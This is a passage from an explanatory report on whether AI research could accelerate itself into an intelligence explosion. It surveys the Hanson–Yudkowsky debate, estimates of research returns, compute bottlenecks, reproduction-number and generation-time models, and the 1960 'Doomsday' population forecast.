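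Hanson treats intelligence as a summary of many separate capacities, much as a composite index summarises many tests. If an index averages ten equally weighted abilities that all start at the same score, doubling one of them raises the average by only 10%. On this view, a project needs a great many separate advances to become more intelligent in general, and it is unlikely to make most of them itself. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI becomes generally powerful and then solves protein structure prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that could not redesign itself, made great progress on that problem in 2020, which fits Hanson's picture better.

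Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build better computer tools and then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in tools that improve tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

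Suppose 100 firms share every improvement, and each improvement leads to 1.1 more, spread evenly among the firms. The economy as a whole has a k of 1.1 and grows exponentially. A firm that keeps its improvement secret gets only a hundredth of those further improvements, so its own k is 0.011 and its progress soon stops. A k measured for a whole economy therefore can't show that one firm could take off alone.

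Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools did not give the team larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could improve the mind that does the research. He also contrasts economies with species. Poorer countries can catch up by copying knowledge from abroad, but hominid genes did not pass to chimpanzees, so hominids kept pulling ahead. Which comparison fits AI depends on how easily developers can use one another's discoveries. Hanson lists information leaks and shared standards among the things that keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky expected very high returns to outweigh these effects, but he conceded that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had made Hanson's scenario more plausible to him.

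Hanson preferred evidence from the growth of whole economies. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated from their pattern that the next would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. The world economy now doubles in roughly 15 years. Hanson's alternative to a local explosion would therefore also be fast, since even at one doubling a month the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

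Hanson defended this method as an "outside view", a forecast from similar past cases that avoids guesses about details. Yudkowsky replied that forecasters choose different past cases and get different answers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, extended Moore's law unchanged to computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky also cited the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that an observed pattern can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. A trend that human researchers produced may not hold for much faster or smarter ones. Both criticisms are sound, but Yudkowsky's alternative requires estimates of difficulty and returns that nobody had made. Hanson also distrusted new abstractions that had not yet proved useful on familiar problems.

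### Why the report gives no number

Yudkowsky calls the subject an open problem and proposes three steps for other researchers. The first is to turn each position into growth curves, equations that relate a stated investment to a stated output. A believer in the fizzle, for example, would have to specify how quickly returns diminish, then check whether the same curve wrongly predicts that hominids needed ever longer for each gain in intelligence. The second step is to put the competing positions into a common framework, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which historical facts count against those assumptions. The final and much harder step is to assign probabilities to a wide range of curves, update them on the historical record, and calculate what the remaining curves predict for AI.

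Yudkowsky stops short of a value for k because, unlike Fermi, he had no theory from which to calculate it. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict at which layer of uranium the pile would become critical. Nobody understood in the same way how much a change to a mind's algorithms or hardware would improve it. The historical records don't fill this gap, since in none of them did a mind redesign itself. (Later researchers have estimated narrower returns, such as how much AI software improves with additional research.)

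Yudkowsky thought even the completed project would give only rough yes-or-no answers to a few questions. He thought it could not predict when an intelligence explosion would happen, because the timing depends on too many unknown quantities. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the computing power of the human brain and used Moore's law to predict when machines would match it. Supercomputers reached his estimate in 2008, earlier than he had predicted, but did not become intelligent.

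Yudkowsky expected a formal model to confirm that an intelligence explosion would happen, because he thought history had already ruled out most regular curves that avoid one. He admitted that if a model that looked trustworthy contradicted him, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

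## Estimating the returns to AI research

Yudkowsky asked other researchers to turn their positions into growth curves, but he did not estimate the return on cognitive reinvestment. Economists already had such a curve for research in general. Several researchers have since fitted it to AI software to find out whether progress would speed up if AI systems did the research. Their central estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, and most of the uncertainty ranges include it.

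### How research produces ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard model in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. A is the level of technology, which in studies of AI usually means efficiency, or how much a system gets done with a given amount of compute.

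The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the yearly progress. If it is 0.8, progress rises only 1.74-fold, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. For example, once AI developers have removed duplicated text from their training data, they have to look for other improvements. If β is 0.6, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about a third; if β is 1, it cuts the rate by half.

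With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 therefore makes growth slow down. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the added labour and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β. The table shows two cases with λ at 0.8, for systems whose efficiency at first grows at a rate of one doubling a year:

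| | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of A, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Ratio λ/β | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate when A doubles | +15% | −13% |
| Time for the first doubling | 11 months | 13 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3 months | 45 months |

The first doublings take almost the same time in each case, so the cases would be hard to tell apart early on. With β at 0.6, A would reach infinity after about seven years.

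### Two numbers called r

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while most of the papers that estimate returns use r for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, which means that growth accelerates, but the ratio alone doesn't determine how sharply. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.4, so the growth rate rises by 32% with each doubling of A. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the ratio is again 2, but the exponent is 1.1 and the growth rate rises by only 7% with each doubling.

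Researchers prefer the ratio because they can estimate it from two growth rates. In the original equation, A grows at a constant rate only if the growing workforce exactly makes up for the harder ideas. This requires λ times the growth rate of L to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

In words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. From here on, r means this ratio.

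### From vision papers to a range of 1 to 4

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the ratio r with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so that two systems can run on the same chips. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Doublings speed up only if the factor is below two. The factor equals 2^(1/r), so r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

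For real software, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on computer vision. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. As a measure of research effort, analysts at Epoch AI counted the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. They obtained an r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson compare this with other fields:

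| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate in the last row is a ratio of two rough numbers. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. Eth and Davidson advise treating the result with especially great caution.

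Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards for two reasons. Developers improve models after the main training run, which might as much as double r, and models gain abilities that no efficiency measure captures, which might double it again. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is an r of about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. Much of the case for a value well above 1 depends on these adjustments, which count the additional progress but not the people who produced it. If that workforce grew faster than the number of vision researchers, the adjustments are too large.

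The vision data also concern the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson think training and running efficiency improve at similar rates, since OpenAI found that in image recognition they doubled every 16 and 15 months respectively. They expect r to fall eventually, because there is a limit to how good a program a fixed stock of chips can run, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

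Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold within a year of AI systems taking over the research, before slowing to a more ordinary pace.

### How reliable are the estimates?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the source of the vision and chess figures, is more cautious about them. It describes dividing one growth rate by another as suitable for back-of-the-envelope calculations. Better methods fit the whole equation to a series of observations, but the equation has three unknowns and the data contain random noise, so estimating them takes at least four observations.

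It is also hard to decide whose research to count. For chess programs, we could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Small groups in new fields often grow much faster than the broader field around them. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of specialists doubles every nine months, r is 0.75 and progress would fizzle. If the broader field doubles every two years, the same progress gives an r of 2, so the conclusion reverses even if every measurement is accurate.

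Efficiency has no single value either. A new method may save a lot of compute on large problems but little on small ones, or help on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. A single reported rate of progress is an average over these differences, and averaging them another way would change the estimate of r.

Erdil and colleagues propose that any useful measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference to progress. They report that often no measure passes this test. This is a more serious problem than a wide error bar, because one can calculate the ratio of two steadily growing quantities even when the data give no sign that one caused the other.

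Chess has a detailed record of software progress. The open-source program Stockfish has improved through frequent updates since 2013, and engineers can measure how much less compute each version needs to play equally well. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably below 1 for chess. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, and Erdil and colleagues found that estimates change substantially depending on how an analyst models such irregularities. For language models, a later estimate using the same kind of equation is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, but it is based only on an average rate of progress instead of a detailed series.

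### More researchers or better ones?

In this model, an AI system comes to need less compute to run, so more copies of it fit on the same chips, but it never becomes more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". It presents the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would where that gave higher returns.

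That reasoning applies once AI systems can do every part of the research as well as people. Before then, the model may be too optimistic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If this is false, extra copies of an AI system can't make up for the tasks it can't do.

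Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, splits research into many tasks that all have to get done. He defines efficiency as the output AI systems deliver per unit of compute on the tasks they can do, and capability as the share of tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, and progress accelerates on its own only if both returns are above 1.

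His returns to efficiency, like the earlier ones, are a ratio of growth rates. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their natural logarithms is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

To estimate the returns to capability, he needs to know how fast the human share of research shrinks. No company publishes a complete list of research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that a model can do all tasks shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and he infers from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did half the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and another to 8%. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He estimates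 the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Returns for both efficiency and capability exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He has more confidence that efficiency is the bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing only the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs. The capability estimate is less reliable than its high value suggests, because it assumes that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as a suite of 96 test tasks, and that METR's recent growth rates apply to real research.

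### Feedback as a product of elasticities

AI systems already help human researchers without replacing them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong this help would have to be to produce self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer doesn't require full automation, and they treat capability as separate from efficiency.

In their model, algorithmic efficiency in training affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find, which is the effect that β describes. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, and these help to find further algorithms. The strength of this longer loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Adding the direct effect gives the condition

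(effect of efficiency on its own progress) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on progress in efficiency) > 1

Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises yearly progress by 0.3% directly and also raises capability by 0.8%. If 1% more capability raises yearly progress by 0.5%, the total increase in yearly progress is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7%. This is less than the 1% increase in efficiency, so the growth rate falls over time. If capability helps twice as much, the total is 1.1%, and the growth rate rises. The effect through capability is the product of two steps, so a weak step reduces the whole effect, and it would be zero if better models didn't help research at all.

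The elasticities can change as AI improves, so an acceleration may be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 1 unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to nearly zero, the total falls only from 2 units to about 1, and further progress depends on improving the other process. Agents that METR asked to speed up the training of a small language model showed a similar pattern. They found the first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars of computing per run they found almost nothing more, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements.

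Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition. AI systems could therefore improve at an accelerating rate at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training run faster, while their usefulness in other work improved slowly. An index made up mostly of mathematics and programming tests would then appear to show a general acceleration. Narrow progress could still improve broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

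Further feedback loops arise when developers spend their growing revenue on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues describe these loops but leave them out of their calculation because they are slower.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

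One calculation puts the returns to AI research, which correspond to r, at 1. It uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, and assumes that research effort tripled too, because staff grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

They measure capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise it as much as additional compute does. (The factor of 2.7 is the number e, which makes natural logarithms convenient here.)

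The unknown factor is the response of research effort to capability. For the product to exceed 1, this response must be greater than 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

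To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear speed-up in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback is a little more than half as strong as it would need to be.

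The comparison at least avoids the problem of arbitrary scales. If Epoch AI made every ECI point half as large, a given increase in compute would bring twice as many points, and both the 15% and the 9% would fall by half. But the inputs are so uncertain that the conclusion could reverse:

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
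| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |

The tenfold rate, one of several published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, covers all stages of a model's training. At that rate, AI research would already be above the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also measures how much faster people work, but research needs compute too, which AI does not supply. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they used. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold.

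The missing number can also be estimated from spending. An older study implies that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. The effect on research as a whole then depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. This share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Companies don't publish it, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that it is still low, but it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

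In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The numbers don't support a much stronger conclusion. They give some reason to doubt that AI research was already accelerating on its own in 2026, but no estimate of when it might start to.

### Does research need more compute?

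Most of these estimates come from years when developers' compute grew rapidly. If researchers made their discoveries by running ever larger experiments, a huge number of automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At a σ of 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between compute and labour in AI research using two models. In their baseline model, the two were good substitutes, so a lack of compute need not stop an intelligence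 explosion. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was near 0. They had little data on research compute and wages, and both later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive.

In an intermediate case, research effort is the product of labour raised to the power 1/3 and experimental compute raised to the power 2/3, which gives a σ of 1. These powers roughly match one estimate of AI developers' costs, in which salaries made up about a third. With compute fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and progress accelerates only if r is above 3. The vision estimate of 1.4 and the language-model estimate of 1.89 would both be well below this threshold.

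Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. If the effective supply of experiments grows as fast as the supply of researchers, the threshold goes back to 1. They also expect automated researchers to find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and prefer methods that need little compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can replace some large ones.

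The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. Eth and Davidson concede that if the best model were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers might learn little from experiments on a model the size of GPT-3. Some evidence suggests that scale matters. Gundlach and co-authors, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that better algorithms for the main stage of training reduced compute needs 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A method that works only in large training runs is of little use to a developer whose compute has stopped growing. But developers had good reason to look for such methods while their compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips they might look for other kinds, and the historical record can't show how well that search would go.

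Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to directly measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what the teams achieve. Such a trial would be expensive, so they propose replacing some of the people with AI agents. The cheapest option is a survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If a manager expected 10% more progress from doubling either alone and 80% more from doubling both, extra automated labour would run into a compute bottleneck almost at once. If the manager expected 60% more from doubling the researchers alone, the bottleneck would be much weaker. Even a clear answer would have to be extrapolated a long way, because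 an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times over while compute stayed fixed.

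## When growth reflects feedback and not capability

Most estimates of the returns to AI research start from growth rates, which can rise because of feedback or because developers add staff and chips. Two analyses separate these causes. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) works out when one improvement in AI leads to further improvements that grow from round to round. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines how long each round takes. Both imply that nobody can tell from a growth curve alone whether AI progress has become self-amplifying.

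### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

R = χa / σ

The gain a is how much a more capable AI system could raise the productivity of AI research. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after the development pipeline, in which a developer reviews new ideas, tests them and builds them into the next system. σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and is unrelated to the logistic function and the elasticity of substitution that earlier sections also called σ.

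Burtsev measures capability by how much more cheaply AI systems can complete a fixed set of tasks, to the same standard and at unchanged prices. Suppose an improvement makes the tasks 1% cheaper. The better system could raise research productivity by 2% (a = 2), but only half of that gain gets through the pipeline (χ = 0.5), so productivity rises by 1%. Further progress also becomes 1.25% harder (σ = 1.25), so research ends up slightly slower than before, and R is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Roughly speaking, an extra improvement leads to 0.8 times as much in the next round and 0.64 times as much in the round after that, so its effect fades.

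Now suppose the developer gets better at reviewing and integrating what the AI produces, which raises χ to 0.75. The same 1% improvement then raises research productivity by 1.5%, which more than offsets the added difficulty. R rises to 1.2, so the effects of an improvement grow from round to round, even though the model is unchanged and would get the same score on any benchmark.

χ can also fall. If AI systems produce ideas faster than people can check them, a smaller share of the ideas reaches the next system. Burtsev stresses that χ is not a measure of autonomy. A laboratory where people approve every change can have a high χ if they work efficiently, while a fully automated one has a low χ if most of its output fails the tests.

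R plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k and matches the quantities economists have tried to estimate. If we measure capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the same as R > 1. Their rough calibration is a 9% gain per ECI point against a required 15%, which corresponds to an R of about 0.6.

Like k, R depends on the scale. Burtsev uses the logarithm of cost, so R is above 1 when the *percentage* growth rate rises with capability. Someone could instead count how many times cheaper the tasks have become. Each 1% improvement then makes the next 1% step a larger absolute gain, which cancels most of the added difficulty, and σ effectively drops from 1.25 to 0.25. The laboratory with an R of 0.8 would have an R of 4 with no change in its research. Burtsev's choice of scale is sensible, but it can't account for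 entirely new abilities, because a task that no system could do at any price has no starting cost.

### Fast below 1, slow above it

In Burtsev's minimal model, more compute or more researchers speed up progress without changing R. They multiply the pace at every level of capability, but each improvement still helps the next one, and makes it harder, by the same percentages as before.

Consider two invented laboratories that start with equally efficient systems. Big Lab has ten times Small Lab's research speed but an R of 0.8. Small Lab has an R of 1.2. With the values of a and σ from the example above and no delay in the feedback, their systems' efficiency grows at these yearly rates:

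| Years elapsed | Big Lab (R = 0.8) | Small Lab (R = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172% | 11% |
| 5 | 56% | 12% |
| 10 | 33% | 14% |
| 18 | 20% | 20% |

Big Lab grows faster for 18 years, although its feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. During that time, an observer who judged feedback by growth would wrongly conclude that Big Lab's was stronger. By the end of the 18 years, Big Lab's systems are about 900 times as efficient as at the start, and Small Lab's only 11 times. Small Lab would take 36 years to catch up, and only if its R stayed at 1.2 throughout.

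Small Lab's acceleration is also very hard to see at first. Its growth rate rises from 11% to 12% in five years, and the errors in any current measure of AI progress would hide that change. Ho and colleagues tested the ECI only on accelerations that at least doubled the speed of progress.

In Burtsev's simulations, little visibly happens when R passes 1. He sets today's capability to 0 and the limit of the current research approach to 1, and places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match recent expert forecasts. He then varies only the gain a. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

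| Gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even a peak R of 0.2 brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, R exceeds 1 only briefly and falls back below it well before AGI, yet the wait for AGI is almost half as long. A slightly smaller gain would have kept R just under 1 throughout and given nearly the same dates. Progress therefore does not suddenly become fast when R crosses 1, although the threshold matters for whether improvements amplify one another.

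R falls again in these simulations because σ rises as capability approaches the limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already reaches 50% of the chip's possible speed, AI can at most double its efficiency. A new method or architecture could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

The dates in the table are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev says he chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its claim that compute does not change R is partly an assumption. If automated researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, more compute lets more of their ideas reach the next system, which raises χ. Burtsev acknowledges this possibility but does not include it in his simulations.

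An R for one company can also mislead because it leaves out feedback between companies. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each company's own R is 0.7, but every improvement leads to 1.1 times as much across the two. Progress in the industry would then amplify itself, and an auditor who looked inside only one company would find no sign of it.

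### How long a round takes

Like k, R contains no information about time, so the speed of growth also depends on the generation time. For a disease, this is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, point out that when the reproduction number is 2, cases roughly double each generation, however long a generation takes.

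The growth rate of an epidemic, however, measures its speed but not its reproduction number. If every generation takes the same time T and cases grow at a continuous rate g, the reproduction number is R = e^(gT). *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies this formula to mosquito-borne viruses. An outbreak that doubles every four months has a reproduction number of 1.4 if a generation takes two months, 2 if it takes four, and 8 if it takes a year. When Parag and colleagues analysed a simulated Ebola epidemic with a generation time a third too short, their estimates of the reproduction number changed noticeably, while their estimates of the growth rate stayed mostly stable.

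When no infections come from outside, cases grow only if the reproduction number is above 1. AI research is more like a town where infected travellers keep arriving, because human researchers supply improvements whether or not AI helps. In such a town, cases can rise even when the local reproduction number is well below 1. Applying the epidemic formula to AI progress would therefore attribute human researchers' work to feedback from AI.

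In AI, one loop runs from an AI system to its improved successor. In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds when it involves rewriting the software around a model, months when it involves improving the main stage of the model's training, and decades when it involves developing new machines that print chips.

Doubling time combines the length of the loop with the size of each gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capability after the loop / capability before it)

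| Generation time | Gain per loop | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.41-fold | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2-fold | 4 months |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 4 months |

All three developers in the table would produce the same trend line, but their prospects differ. The developer with a 12-month loop might shorten it a great deal by automating slow steps. The two-month loop may already be close to the time it takes to train and test a model, in which case that developer would need larger gains to speed up.

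Shorter feedback loops can accelerate growth by themselves. Suppose each loop makes AI systems 20% more capable, the first loop takes 12 months, and each later loop takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of about one month. Capability at first grows by 20% a year. After 12 loops, or a little under five years, it grows about ninefold a year, although each loop still adds only 20%. The acceleration then stops because the loops can't get any shorter. Someone who extended the trend without the one-month minimum would have predicted infinite capability four months later.

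Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. He expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases: steady exponential growth at the speed of human research, rising growth rates as the generation time falls, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. If a developer has Small Lab's R of 1.2 and a six-month delay before an improvement speeds up research, a small lead over the path it would otherwise have followed takes about 30 years to double. The doubling time falls to 4.8 years at ten times the research speed and 2.2 years at a hundred times. Extra effort can't bring it below 1.9 years unless the developer shortens the delay.

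### What a singularity would require

When r is above 1 in the equation dA/dt = k · A^r, capability (A) reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord argues that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. For example, if dA/dt = A², with t in years and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each feedback loop instead takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite at every date because only finitely many loops fit into any finite period.

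Ord proves that with separate loops, a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- Capability rises past every limit if the loops continue forever.

Loops of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to a year, so adding just one point per loop would be enough for a singularity. If the n-th loop instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the loops still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so no gain per loop, however large, can produce a singularity.

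In one of Ord's comparisons, a process without a singularity grows far faster over the next few decades than a process with one, which shows that the conditions for a singularity have little to do with speed. In the first process, the n-th loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four loops, or about two years. In the second process, the n-th loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. It takes about a hundred years to reach its singularity, and after fifty years A has gained only about 70 points.

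Ord therefore warns against reading his result as reassurance. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Why a finite record cannot settle it

The growth rate of AI capability can keep rising without capability becoming infinite at any finite date. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability is then about 310 times its starting value after a year and 81 million times after two. With the equation dA/dt = k · A^r, however, the rising growth rate would mean that r is above 1 and a singularity is coming.

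A longer record would not solve the problem without an assumption about the form of the curve. If observers followed a measure from 100 to 10,000 and found that its monthly growth rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the data would fit a growth rate proportional either to the logarithm of capability or to capability raised to the power 0.15.

| Capability | Growth rate, logarithmic formula | Growth rate, power formula |
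|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 million | 40% | 80% |
| 1 trillion | 60% | 320% |

Between 100 and 10,000, the formulas never differ by more than one percentage point, far less than the errors in real measurements. With instantaneous feedback, the power formula gives infinite capability about 33 months after the record ends, while the logarithmic formula gives about 170 million at that time and never reaches infinity. Both formulas have an elasticity above 1 throughout the record, so measuring it can't distinguish them. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how far the generation time could shrink.

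The best-known forecast of this kind is *Doomsday* (1960), in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that they fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to 24 estimates of world population. In their best fit, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. *Time* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would approach infinity.

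The forecast did well for several decades. In 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was ahead of the curve. It fell behind around 2000, as *End of the world in 2026?* shows. The same page lets readers adjust the curve, and a version with the singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well. Two thousand years of data were therefore not enough to determine when the singularity would happen, or whether it would happen at all, and records of AI progress cover only a few years.

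### What changes with the scale

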